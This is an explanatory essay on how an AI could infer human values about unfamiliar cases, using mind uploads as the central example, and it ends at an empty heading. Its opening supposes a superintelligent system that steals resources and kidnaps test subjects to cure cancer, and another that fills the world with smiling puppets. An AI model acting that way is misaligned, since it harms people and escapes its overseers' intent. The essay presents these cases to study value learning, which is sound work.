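# Inferring human values about unfamiliar cases by modelling human reasoning

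## What it means to infer values about an unfamiliar case

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which an AI system infers what people value from evidence such as their choices, statements and judgements, instead of following a goal that its programmers wrote down. Soares (2015) explains the motivation in *The Value Learning Problem*. A machine far more capable than people, if its only goal were to cure cancer, might steal resources or kidnap test subjects, because nothing in the goal rules this out and programmers cannot list in advance everything they would want to forbid. Soares compares specifying values to recognising cats in video. Nobody can write a good rule for what a cat looks like, but a programmer can train a system on examples of cats, and something similar might work for values.

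The examples, though, come from situations that people have already met. An unfamiliar case is a situation unlike those that supplied the evidence about a person's values. Take the upload, a running computer copy of a particular person's brain (some writers call it an "em", short for emulation). Suppose you have never heard of uploads and have no opinion about them, and a visitor tells you that she can make them but needs your permission. You might look for things that an upload resembles, read some philosophy, or imagine one in pain and see whether that bothers you. An AI answering the visitor on your behalf would need to work out what you would decide.

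### What the visitor is asking

Her request bundles together several questions, and a person can answer them in different ways.

For many people, whether the copy matters morally will depend on whether it is conscious. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes two camps. Biological theorists hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious, while functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the material. Chalmers leans towards the functionalists. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that have exactly the same inputs and outputs. The person behaves as before and still says that she is conscious. Either her consciousness vanishes when a single neuron is replaced, or it fades without her noticing, or it stays. Chalmers finds the first two hard to believe. His argument assumes that a computer can reproduce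 what a neuron does, which he grants is a substantive claim.

Even if a copy of a person is conscious, it may not be the same person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. He then imagines a scan that creates a digital copy, DigiDave, and leaves the original, BioDave, alive. DigiDave presumably has some rights, but it seems natural that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends. Chalmers is unsure whether he would survive a scan that destroyed his brain, and says he would hesitate before undergoing one.

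Someone who is quite sure that uploads are conscious may still not know whether it is acceptable to pause or duplicate one. The Cold Takes blog post *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* describes digital people who copy themselves to finish a task, after which the temporary copy retires to a pleasant virtual life and runs very slowly to save money. Others copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem, and keep only the most successful version. The same person may have no idea whether slowing a copy down wrongs it, or whether discarding hundreds of near-identical copies is like hundreds of deaths.

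All this remains hypothetical. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had joined an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault reviewed the wave of virtual-fly demonstrations that followed later that year and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay. The brain model behind Eon's code therefore assigns every neuron the same threshold and time constants, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. For humans, a researcher who studied the subject for a year expects a brain running on a computer in the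 next few decades, but not the next few years (Asimov Press, *Building Brains on a Computer*). People alive today may have to give the visitor an answer, though none of them has met an upload.

### Why past choices say little

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the difficulty of inferring values about unfamiliar cases the value generalisation problem. For example, he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had occasion to show it by, say, running away from one. He defines a value as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if she encountered it. On this definition, people have values about things they have never thought of. Call the full set of a person's values *V*, and the part that her behaviour has shown *S*. An AI's model of her values can match *V*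 on every outcome in *S* and still be wrong about everything outside *S*.

In some domains, data about other people helps predict what a person will value in a case unfamiliar to her. Spotify predicts fairly well whether a listener will enjoy a band she has never heard, because millions of others have heard it. But de Font-Reaulx points out that no such data exists for an outcome that has never happened to anyone. Inferring values also becomes harder as AI becomes more capable, because a system that can develop new technologies needs to be right about how people would value whatever those technologies bring about, rather than just which songs they would like.

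An example from American law shows why a system needs to record the reasons for people's preferences as well as the preferences themselves. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) recalls that a landowner traditionally controlled everything above his land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". The invention of the aeroplane raised the question of whether a farmer could forbid flights over his field. Congress declared the airways public and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946, probably, Sotala suggests, because the change did landowners little harm and made a new kind of travel possible. A system that had stored only the preference "ownership extends upwards without limit" could not have reached that judgement.

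Not knowing the reasons for someone's choices can cause trouble in everyday cases too. In an interview for *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?* (Creighton, 2019), Sotala describes a driver who always takes the longer route to save money, until he has a heart attack and needs an emergency room. An inference based only on his past choices would wrongly favour the longer route that day.

Soares also points out that a set of examples may never vary the feature that matters. Suppose the training data rates happy people highly and suffering people poorly. The data fits the rules "happy people are good" and "human-shaped things that proclaim happiness are good" equally well. A system that learned the second rule might fill the world with animatronic puppets. The data included no smiling puppet with a low rating because the point seemed too obvious. The upload case has a similar gap. The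 upload lacks a living body, but every being you have ever felt sorry for had one, so your record cannot show whether you were responding to the mind or to the body.

A record of someone's words may have the same limit. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them for the same underlying reasons. They illustrate simulation with a language model trained on a person's diary, an example they do not present as a test result. The model could reproduce her style and opinions convincingly, they argue, but would probably fail in novel scenarios, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it.

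Unfamiliarity comes in degrees. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong puts a car in a slightly different colour at one end, because it is still a car and there is only one sensible way to extend the concept. At the other end are changes in a person's or machine's whole picture of what exists, where it is "really not clear what to do". The scorpion case is near the car, since anyone can predict that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. Uploads are near the other end, so an AI that predicts values correctly in the scorpion case has not shown that it would do so for uploads.

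### World-models, latent variables, reward functions and planners

A few technical terms recur in work on value learning, and each has a homely counterpart.

A world-model is a mind's or machine's internal picture of what exists and how it behaves. In one of de Font-Reaulx's examples, Miriam believes that a vaccination will lower her chance of catching flu. That belief is part of her world-model.

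Latent variables are the things a world-model infers rather than observes directly. If you infer from a friend's smile and voice that she is happy, her happiness is a latent variable. Whether an upload feels anything would be another, though people agree much less about what counts as a sign of it.

A reward function scores outcomes by how good they are for the agent. Miriam's reward function gives flu a bad score, but it need not score vaccination at all, since she wants the injection only to prevent flu. If an AI sees her get vaccinated and concludes that she finds injections rewarding, it has confused the reward with the means to it and will offer her the wrong things later.

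A planner is the process that turns a reward function and beliefs into choices, and it may be biased or careless. For example, if Ben takes a can of anchovies off the shelf, he may like anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. He may also want tuna and be able to read the label, but grab the wrong can in a hurry, which is a fault in the planner. An observer sees the same choice in all three cases. Inverse reinforcement learning, the main technical method for learning values from behaviour, tries to infer the reward function from such choices, so it has to assume something about the planner. This assumption matters most in what the essay *What is ambitious value learning?* calls ambitious value learning, which aims to learn what people care about well enough that an AI could serve it better than they do themselves. An AI that cannot tell people's mistakes from their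 wishes will fall short of this aim because it will reproduce the mistakes.

Values can also become hard to apply when a world-model changes. Soares imagines programmers who train a system to make diamond, labelling examples by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then discovers nuclear physics. Its new world-model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but not atoms as basic objects, and it may find no diamond anywhere unless it somehow learns that by "carbon" the programmers meant a nucleus with six protons. Someone who hears about uploads for the first time faces a milder version of this problem. She used to apply "person" to a mind and a living body together, and now she has to decide which of them she meant.

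### Three things an AI could aim at

In a new case, "what people value" can mean what they would say at once, what they would conclude after learning the facts and thinking it over (their considered judgement), or what is right regardless of what anyone thinks.

What a person wants now can differ from what they would want if they were better informed. De Font-Reaulx describes a smoker who values smoking only because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health. An AI would help him smoke if it followed his present wish, but not if it followed his better-informed one, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open which it should follow. The difference could be larger with uploads. A person might say today that an upload is just a program. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that they are conscious.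 This prediction about people's opinions could be correct even if the biological theorists are right and uploads feel nothing.

Some philosophers hold that AI should aim at what is right. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, find it "far from obvious" that AI should be aligned with human preferences, given that some humans are sadists. Sotala, in the interview with Creighton, doubts that there is any true fact about which values are correct, and would look for an arrangement that as many people as possible could accept. The question of whether an AI must model human reasoning concerns people's immediate answers and their considered judgements. If there are moral facts of the kind Dale and Saad have in mind, an AI might conceivably discover them without relying on human psychology.

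A considered judgement is much harder to check than an immediate answer. A researcher can describe an upload to a thousand people, record their immediate answers, and compare these with the AI's prediction. But people have mostly not yet formed considered judgements about uploads. The relevant facts are not yet known, since, as Chalmers notes, there is nothing close to an orthodox theory of what sorts of system can be conscious. Careful thought also may not lead a person to a single conclusion. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, participants agreed that someone who hears convincing argument A but not B could end up with different life goals from someone who hears B but not A. One participant hoped that the order of arguments would rarely turn something very important to him into something unimportant.

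Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* questions the idea that an idealised version of you settles what you should value. The problems he names are circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. Roughly, you already need values to choose which idealised self to trust, several such selves may disagree, and deferring to any of them treats what may partly be your own decision as a discovery. An experimenter can give people facts and a week to think, then ask them again. This gets closer to considered judgement than a quick survey does, though nobody can directly measure how much closer.

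### Three ways for an AI to reach an answer

An AI could have human-like innate drives, the inborn reactions, such as sympathy, from which a person's learned values seem to grow. Such an AI would hear about uploads, think about them, and be moved or unmoved much as a person would. There is some reason to expect these reactions to extend to new cases. Sotala draws on research in which emotions respond to how a person appraises a situation, not to its physical features, so the death of a parent and the loss of a treasured possession both cause sadness. The psychologists he quotes add that if cloning oneself became possible, a man who wanted the ability and believed he had lost it would feel sad.

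Alternatively, an AI could model human reasoning without sharing it, as someone bored by opera can still choose a good seat for a friend who loves it. Soares sketches a design in which the programmers label one part of the system's world-model as the model of its operator, write rules for extracting the operator's preferences from that part, and have the system rate outcomes by those preferences. Given the visitor's request, the system would work through how you would think about uploads and act on the result, without having any feelings about uploads itself.

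The remaining possibility is to query only a value component, the supposed part of human thinking that produces values and can be separated from the rest. The AI would do its own reasoning about how uploads work and what making them would lead to. It would then describe the case to a model of the value component and get back a valuation, without imitating the way you reason about computers or brains. The interface is the set of terms used to describe the case and to return the answer. An interface in purely human terms might presuppose the answer, since calling the upload "a person" or "a program" largely settles it. This is why there is interest in natural abstractions, high-level concepts that very different minds would be expected to form because many parts of the world carry information about the same pattern. Among AI safety researchers, John Wentworth tentatively expects a value component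 to exist and calls it the "human-value-generator", while Steven Byrnes doubts that deciding what to care about is separate from thinking in general.

Must an AI model how people reason to work out what they would value in an unfamiliar case? The answer depends on whether the value component can be separated from the rest of human thinking and queried through an interface whose terms are not specific to humans. If it can, the AI could leave most of human reasoning out of its model. Otherwise, the AI has to model all the reasoning that leads a person to a view about uploads, including the analogies she happens to use and the mistakes she makes.

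## The argument over whether valuing can be separated from reasoning

Wentworth and Byrnes argued about the value component in May 2022, in the comments on a post by Byrnes about ways to control an AI that works like a human brain. One of Byrnes's worries was how an AI would handle edge cases if programmers managed to give it the goal of human flourishing, a concept it had learned from examples. He asked what flourishing would mean in a future with brain-computer hybrids and superintelligent octopuses, and admitted that he had no good answer to what the AI should do there. Wentworth was more hopeful, but the claim he defended changed during the exchange.

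### The exchange of May 2022

Byrnes began with a doubt about Wentworth's research on natural abstractions. A capable AI will add concepts to its world-model, including some that people cannot understand and some for things that do not exist yet. If it considers a plan to invent mind uploading, it probably has to judge the plan by the world it would create. A concept that programmers have specified for today's world may have no definite meaning in that future world.

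Wentworth expected the AI's new concepts to be of a familiar type. Someone who grew up in a desert may have no concept of snow but can understand it once she sees it. If people can understand the new concepts, he wrote, it should be "conceptually straightforward" to model how people would reason about or value them.

Byrnes answered with the example of the visitor who wants permission to make uploads. Byrnes said that to decide whether to give it, he would mainly test which thoughts triggered his own feeling of caring. He believed that engineers could build an AI that does the same by giving it human-like innate drives. But anyone who could do that would arguably have solved the whole safety problem, so he suspected that Wentworth had something else in mind.

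Wentworth replied that the AI does not need human drives itself, only a model of the human reasoning algorithm good enough to work out what value people would assign to an upload. He did not want the AI to rely on human-like reasoning for anything except values, because he expected an AI that did so to do something catastrophically stupid, much as people do.

Up to this point, nobody had claimed that human reasoning has a separate value component. None was needed, because an AI could model all of a person's reasoning, consult the model only on questions of value, and do its own thinking about everything else. Byrnes then objected that deciding whether to care about uploads uses the same mental activities as making sense of a confusing topic or proving a theorem. The claim that valuing can be separated from other reasoning was a response to this objection.

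Wentworth granted that the activities might overlap heavily. He still expected, "weakly, not confidently", that the human-value-generator factors out from the rest of human reasoning in some natural way, and that its interface is not specific to humans. He thought Byrnes was imagining something that copies far more of human reasoning than Wentworth had in mind.

The two claims are compatible. An accountant uses the same arithmetic to work out wages and taxes, but the tax rates are in a table that a computer could copy and use. If valuing is like that, Byrnes can be right about the mental activities and Wentworth right about the component. To rule out the component, Byrnes would have to show that there is no table, or that it has no entry for anything new until the person has reasoned about it. He did not try to show either in 2022. Wentworth gave a reason for wanting such a table but did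 not argue that one exists.

### The fusion power generator

That reason comes from Wentworth's earlier post, *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. He imagines asking GPT-N, a future successor of the language model GPT-3, to design a fusion generator so cheap and simple that he could build it in his garage. The design works, he shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. He never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb, though GPT-N would have answered yes. Now anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead in a garage, and nobody can withdraw the plans.

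The inventor is sure of his values. He would hate to live in that world, and would have said so at once if asked. He failed to ask the right question about the world, and an AI that reasons as he does will fail to ask it too. Wentworth concluded that the AI must somehow use human values without copying the other specifics of how a human would think about the situation.

He also argues that the problem grows with the power of the AI, since the most valuable machines to ask for are those that people cannot think through for themselves. A table saw is usually safe because its dangers are obvious, but a person with a powerful AI is more like a two-year-old playing on one. Some table saws now stop when the blade touches skin, and Wentworth would like AI designers to do something similar by asking the right safety questions once, during design, so that users don't have to ask them every time. Under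 the post he tells a story about an aeroplane, possibly the B-52, that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear until someone put a small rubber wheel on its lever.

Byrnes did not think the scenario was about AI. He pointed out that an inventor who had worked on the generator for years without GPT-N could have made the same mistake, and Wentworth agreed. Byrnes therefore regarded it as an ordinary oversight, with remedies such as courses that teach inventors to look for unintended consequences, structured interviews, and red teams to find flaws. These would not catch everything, but neither would any AI, because no AI will be omniscient. Some people are much less prone than others to wishful thinking and intellectual laziness, yet have fairly normal moral intuitions. Byrnes hoped to build an AI that had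 human-like drives and resembled those people.

Wentworth replied that the ability to notice subtle problems has to grow along with the ability to build things. This is a good answer to the training courses, since a human red team cannot examine a design that no human understands, but a weaker one to Byrnes's AI, which might also get better at noticing problems as it became more capable.

Readers of the original post raised other objections. One doubted that users would keep making such mistakes at the same rate, since accidents have probably become rarer over the last few centuries as people learned to handle dangerous technology. Another thought the story was about misuse, because an AI could serve its user's values perfectly and still spread a technology that lets someone else destroy the world. A third noted that value learning offers a direct solution, because an AI that had inferred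 the inventor's values would see that he did not want a generator with those consequences. But this reader was reluctant to rely on that solution, since the AI might be wrong about the inventor's values, become overconfident or manipulate him. The reader suggested that the AI should help only when it believes the inventor understands what his request will lead to.

This last suggestion would give Wentworth much of what he wants without a value component. The AI searches for the consequences itself, finds the bomb, tells the inventor (or a complete model of the inventor's reasoning) and asks again. The inventor still does all the reasoning that leads from the facts to a verdict. So the scenario is a good argument for letting the AI reason about physics itself, but it gives no reason to believe that anything less than a whole human mind can supply the human judgement.

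The remaining difficulty is deciding what to tell him. A new kind of generator has thousands of consequences, and the AI already needs some grasp of human values to choose the bomb as the one to mention. That choice is easy because nearly everyone would want to know about the bomb. It is less obvious what a person most needs to hear about uploads before she answers the visitor.

### Byrnes's dilemma

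Byrnes had a further objection, to the whole idea of an AI that consults a model of human judgement. To him it sounded as if Wentworth wanted to write the code for an AI with human-like drives, "stamp the word subroutine on that code", and build an outer AI that could query it. His reasoning, with the unstated steps filled in, goes like this:

1. Working out whether to care about something new takes the same mental activities as any other hard thinking, so a program that can do it is more or less a complete human-like mind.
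2. Either this program never wants to do anything bad or stupid, or it sometimes does.
3. If it never does, programmers could put it in charge by itself, and the outer AI is redundant.
4. If it sometimes does, the outer AI may not be able to recognise this and stop it.
5. So the outer AI is either redundant or an unreliable safeguard.

But the third step fails if the subroutine only reports values, returning how good or bad the person would find a described case without ever planning or acting. A patient may know exactly how much she would give up to keep the use of her hands and still need a surgeon. Similarly, a subroutine that reported values perfectly could not design a reactor or foresee what people would do with one, so the outer AI would still have much to do.

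The fourth step still applies in a different form. A subroutine that only reports cannot do anything bad, but its report can be wrong, and an outer AI with no other source of human values has little to check it against. The outer AI could describe the same case in several ways and look for contradictions, but this would not catch a consistent error. It could also ask living people, but they may have no settled view on uploads either.

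Byrnes might answer that a program that thinks as people do cannot merely report what people value. Thinking about a hard question involves deciding what to consider next, and people's decisions about that depend partly on what they want. A detailed model of someone deliberating about uploads would include her wish to stop thinking about an unpleasant possibility. Engineers could restrict the program's output to a single number, but her wish could still affect that number.

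The subroutine could be well-meaning but ignorant, like the inventor. Byrnes wrote "bad or stupid", so this case belongs under the fourth step. Here the outer AI looks useful because it knows about bombs. It can notice that the subroutine approved the generator without considering them, supply the missing fact and ask again. An outer AI that understands physics better than the subroutine can catch its mistakes about physics, but it has no such advantage in catching mistakes about value. If the subroutine has all the facts and still reports that nobody need care about uploads, the outer AI has no grounds for overruling it.

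The two sorts of mistake are hard to tell apart in the case of uploads. "You may pause an upload, because it feels nothing" sounds like a claim of fact, but the outer AI could not correct it as it would correct a claim about a reactor, because there is no orthodox theory of which systems are conscious. An outer AI therefore helps most when the consequences are physical and people agree on how to value them, which is not the case with uploads.

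The dilemma also depends on its first step, which Wentworth disputes. If a small value component exists, a program that contains only that component is not a complete mind. Nobody could put it in charge, and the outer AI would not be redundant. The dilemma is therefore a good argument against a design in which the subroutine is a whole human-like agent that makes its own plans, but it is not an independent argument against the value component.

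### Innate drives and the moral circle

Byrnes has since given a more detailed account of where he thinks caring comes from, and his own account contains a separation. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, begins life with random settings and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives that the genes specify. It acts roughly as a reward function in which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good.

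This division is in the wrong place for Wentworth's purpose. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes innate drives as circuits that respond to signals such as hormones and need not correspond to any familiar concept. He contrasts them with desires, such as his own for world peace and for a nap. A desire is a concept in the person's world-model that was active just before a reward and so now seems good in itself. If this is right, an AI could not use the innate drives alone to evaluate the visitor's request, because they contain no concept of an upload. Desires do involve concepts, but those concepts belong to the world-model the person uses to think about everything else.

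Byrnes considers two sources of reward especially important for morality. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to see a friend happy and unpleasant to see her suffer. Approval Reward is a similar reaction for the case where the friend is thinking about you, and Byrnes traces pride and the following of norms largely to it. (Towards enemies the signs flip, which gives spite. He would prefer to leave that out of an AI.)

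These rewards can come from thought alone. If you realise an hour after a confusing remark that it was a compliment, you feel pleased then, although nothing around you has changed. Byrnes uses spiders to explain why a brain might work this way. Genes can build a detector for a big spider in plain view, but not for one you only have reason to believe is nearby. If the brain punished only the sight of spiders, you could avoid the punishment by closing your eyes. So he proposes that learned predictors extend the innate reaction to situations that resemble the original one. By the same mechanism, imagining an upload in pain could cause real displeasure.

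On this account, moral reasoning consists largely of thinking various thoughts and noticing which seem appealing. The result depends on how a person pictures the case. Byrnes notes that sympathy for someone can weaken or fail to arise if you don't think about him, if you see him as an automaton, an enemy or someone unimportant, or if you wrongly believe he is doing well. Sympathising with someone who is suffering is unpleasant, so people have a motive to think in these ways. The owner of a company that ran on the labour of uploads might find it comfortable to regard them as automata. Sympathy can also go to things that do not merit it. Byrnes gives teddy bears as a silly example and Blake Lemoine's attempt to help LaMDA, a Google language model, as a real one.

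He takes this up again in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), where he discusses the moral circle, the set of beings that receive a person's or an AI's sympathy. He thinks people have inborn ways of detecting other people, based on faces, gaits, speech sounds and soft touch. The resulting sympathy reliably includes family members and excludes bacteria. Individuals and cultures differ over cases in between, such as flies.

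Byrnes adds that "generalization" is too simple a description of this process, because it is bound up with motivation and understanding. Someone who has always regarded bees as automata may start to care about them after reading a blog post or finding that people she admires have started to care. He also speculates that until some time around 1300–800 BC, realistic images seemed alive to adults in the Near East, who fed and dressed their idols and took them to visit other idols. If he is right, people with much the same innate drives as ours drew the moral circle very differently.

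Most of this counts against a separate value component that an AI could query on its own. A person's eventual feelings about uploads would depend on what she reads, whom she admires and what she would rather not think about, and an AI would have to model all of that to predict her answer. Valuing also influences belief. Byrnes uses the word "valence" for how good or bad a thought seems, and in *Valence & Normativity* (2023) he treats it as what all desires and values are made from. In *Valence & Beliefs* he argues that valence also affects beliefs, both because it helps to control thinking and because people sense it in themselves and treat it as information.

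This is also awkward for Byrnes's hope of an AI with human feelings and few human failings. If motivated thinking comes from the same drives as sympathy, an AI with those drives may also avoid unwelcome facts. Sharing human drives also might not give it human views. Byrnes warns that these drives have always operated in people with human bodies who grew up in a human culture at human speed, and that they might produce different behaviour in an AI. He still favours an AI with a modified set of human-like drives that tries to work out the truth about the dangers of AI and discusses it with people. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but his other ideas seem worse to him.

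Byrnes raises another difficulty, which would apply to a value component copied from a human mind. If programmers keep training an AI's gut reactions on fresh labels of good and bad, new technology will eventually lead to cases where the labels don't match what the programmers intended. If they stop at some point, the AI's world-model will go on changing until the old reactions no longer mean what they used to. Byrnes thinks even armchair philosophy could change a world-model this much. He leans towards continuing to update, partly because human societies already do. If he is right, a value component copied from someone who had never heard of uploads might give her first reaction to them, but not her considered judgement.

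All of this is one researcher's hypothesis about how the brain works, and that researcher, Byrnes, calls his 2024 account a sketch. His case against separation would be much weaker if brain studies found a separate system that assigns value to new and abstract things.

### Reward as evidence about values

Wentworth took a different approach in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), written with David Lorell. They start from the fact that people make discoveries about their own values. If someone tries a thing she thought she wanted and finds it disappointing, she had a false belief about what she valued. People must therefore have some internal picture of their values, which they revise in response to evidence. Wentworth and Lorell propose that this evidence is reward, meaning signals such as enjoyment and disgust.

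They illustrate this with escamoles, a Mexican dish. You try some, enjoy them and conclude that they are good. Then someone tells you that escamoles are ant larvae. You picture yourself eating squirming larvae, feel disgusted and lower your estimate of how good they are. Someone else tells you they are very healthy. You already believe that health is valuable, so you raise your estimate again, this time without any reward signal. Later you reflect that you have an automatic aversion to putting insects in your mouth. The aversion accounts for your disgust, so the disgust is weak evidence about your values, and you partly disregard it. Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Once you know one cause of a piece of evidence, the evidence gives less support to other causes.

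The sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, explains what these beliefs are about by comparing a person's values to a fictional character. Harry Potter does not exist, but you can still discover things about him, because the books and films fit together as depictions of one boy. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell hold that a person's values are real to the extent that a single consistent valuation would compactly explain a large number of her reward signals. They acknowledge that whether the signals fit together in this way is an empirical question. If the signals do not, someone who denies that the person's values exist is right.

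In one respect, this account considerably strengthens the case for separation. It treats reasoning about your values as a way of finding out what they are, and there can be more than one way to find that out. An AI would not need to repeat your back-and-forth over the escamoles. It could consider the same rewards, reason about them better than you did and reach a more accurate estimate of your values than your own.

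Another part of Wentworth and Lorell's account weakens the case for separating valuing from reasoning. They suggest that beliefs about values belong to the same system as all other beliefs. You raised your estimate of escamoles because of a belief about nutrition, and you discounted your disgust because of a belief about human instincts. An AI would have to follow both inferences to predict your conclusion. You have no direct experience of uploads, so you can rely only on your feelings when you imagine one and your beliefs about minds and computers. So even if values are separate from reasoning, a person's considered judgement depends on reasoning, and an AI that aims at considered judgement still has to model it.

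A person's values might also differ from what she thinks she ought to value. Wentworth argues in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025) that human values do not match what people mean by goodness. An AI that looked for her values in his sense might find that she does not care about uploads, although she believes a good person would.

In the comments on the sequel, Byrnes questioned how anyone decides which rewards count as evidence. Wentworth and Lorell had compared a drug rush to a fault in a television. If half the screen turns blue, you assume the set is faulty, not that the object on the screen has turned into a blue square. Byrnes replied that some people say they love the drug and plan to take it again. He thinks someone treats the rush as her own desire if the idea of herself pursuing the drug appeals to her, and as interference if it doesn't, and that her feelings about that idea may have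 social causes. In his milder example, someone whose allergy pill makes her tired may resent the tiredness for a while as something that is happening to her, then decide that she simply wants to sleep.

Someone replied in the thread that this was mostly compatible with the post, since a person's world-model includes a model of herself, and she can value a thing differently from the prospect of herself pursuing it. Another commenter brought up rats that dislike very salty water until they are short of salt, and then like it. The rats' values may have changed, or they may always have valued keeping their bodies in balance. The answer in the thread was to choose whichever description explains the rewards more compactly.

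That may settle the matter for rats and salt. But suppose you watch an upload with a human face crying on a screen, and you feel sorry for it. You might take the feeling as evidence that you value its welfare, or you might explain it away, as you did with the disgust, because a crying face on a doll would have moved you too. The feeling is the same in both cases, so to choose between these readings you would need a view about whether anyone is there to suffer and whether that is what you care about in other people. So Wentworth and Lorell have explained what a value component could consist of, but they have not shown that people have one.

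### When people agree on everyday cases

Charlie Steiner, another writer on value learning, took a position between the two in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (July 2019). Armstrong had proposed collecting "partial preferences", simple comparisons in which a person finds A better than B, together with the mental model she was using at the time. An AI would then combine them into a ranking of possible histories of the world. Steiner liked this more than most proposals but thought much depended on how the AI describes a person in the first place.

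Wanting to stay healthy does not specify what the parts of your cells should be doing. At present, someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to keep her organs as they are might make the same choices. With better technology, their choices could differ. The first might be happy to become a cyborg, while the second would refuse. Steiner worries that an AI trained only to predict people would drift towards descriptions at the level of organs and cells, because these allow more accurate predictions. Such an AI could predict your choices correctly until you were offered an artificial organ better than your own.

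A commenter objected that this proves too much. Human brains also differ in how they encode the world, yet a traveller who makes an honest effort can learn the values of people in a foreign country reasonably well. Steiner partly accepted what this implied about humans. He agreed that people who agree on all the everyday cases can reach very different conclusions about new ones, such as trolley problems (dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several) or visions of utopia. He suspected that the traveller succeeds by learning the foreigners' concepts well enough to take the right steps in reasoning. If she saw only a snippet of their behaviour and could not talk to them, she would do much worse, and he thought that many value-learning schemes put the AI in that position.

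An AI built on Steiner's view would have to know what a person means by words such as "healthy" and how she reasons from those meanings to a verdict, but it would not have to copy the inventor's failure to think of bombs. It would need less than Byrnes's whole human-like mind and more than Wentworth's component. Steiner's examples make this plausible but do not show how many of a person's reasoning steps the AI needs.

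Two people who have always agreed about the suffering of humans and animals might disagree about uploads. One says that uploads matter because they feel pain, and the other that they do not matter because they are not alive. If the difference lies in their value components, Wentworth's AI could query each component and infer both views correctly. But the difference may instead lie in how they understand pain and life, and the AI could then miss it by describing the upload to both components in the same neutral terms.

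The commenter thought that better machine learning could deal with all this. The system would find every reasonable way of generalising from what it knows about a person, construct cases where these generalisations conflict, and ask her about them. For instance, it could ask whether she would swap a working kidney for a better artificial one. It would not need to generalise perfectly if it could detect when its model might not apply and ask her then.

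Steiner replied that "generalising" covers several tasks. The first is predicting more answers of the kind the system has already seen. The second, which is harder, is going beyond them, as when a system that has learned to write the numbers from 0 to 20 in binary has to write 33. The third is giving better answers than the people who supplied the examples. Progress on the first need not bring progress on the others, because the examples alone do not determine how to continue.

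He also distrusted what people say about remote cases, since they sometimes say foolish things to protect their self-image. An AI that asked people its hardest questions might treat a confident guess as strong evidence. He wanted the AI to model the person and treat her preferences as objects within that model. The commenter's method should work for the kidney, because most people could say what they would want. Someone who hears for the first time that she may pause an upload might have to make up her mind on the spot, and her answer could depend on which comparison happened to occur to her.

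## What choices reveal when the reasoning behind them is unknown

If people's snap answers about uploads are unreliable, an AI could infer their values from their behaviour instead. Inverse reinforcement learning does this, but it requires an assumption about the planner, the process that turns a person's values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without such an assumption, an AI cannot rule out any set of values, however much behaviour it observes.

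### Opposite values, same behaviour

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, the reward function *R* gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1, and the planner *p* turns *R* into a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with her behaviour if *p*, given *R*, returns the policy she follows. They suppose that the AI already knows this policy and the environment perfectly, so it can predict everything she will do and only has to find the right pair.

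Suppose a woman turns down the visitor who wants permission to make uploads. At least three pairs fit:

- She is rational and has the reward function *R*, which scores refusing higher. She does what she wants.
- She is anti-rational and has the reward function −*R*. She wants the uploads made, but reliably picks the option she likes least.
- She follows a fixed policy and has a reward function that is zero everywhere. She refuses as automatically as a knee jerks, and wants nothing.

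These pairs all predict the same behaviour from her in every case, not just this refusal. The anti-rational planner does what the rational planner would do with the opposite reward function, so given −*R* it returns the same policy as the rational planner given *R*. The fixed policy doesn't depend on the reward function, so it is compatible with every reward function. This proves that whatever a person does and whatever she values, some planner leads from those values to that behaviour.

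An AI that knows nothing about a person's planner cannot rule out a large loss by acting cautiously, either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are milder. An AI can't tell from someone's choices whether they score everything twice as high, but this is harmless because the choices would be the same either way. An AI can resolve some other ambiguities by watching a rational person in enough different environments. But no number of environments would let it rule out the anti-rational pair.

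In physics, an ambiguity like this would not matter. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that if two theories always make the same predictions, no data will ever distinguish them, but either can be used to predict. But an AI that acts for the woman has to do more than predict her choices. It will turn the visitor away if it adopts *R* and let her go ahead if it adopts −*R*.

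### Why the simplest explanation does not help

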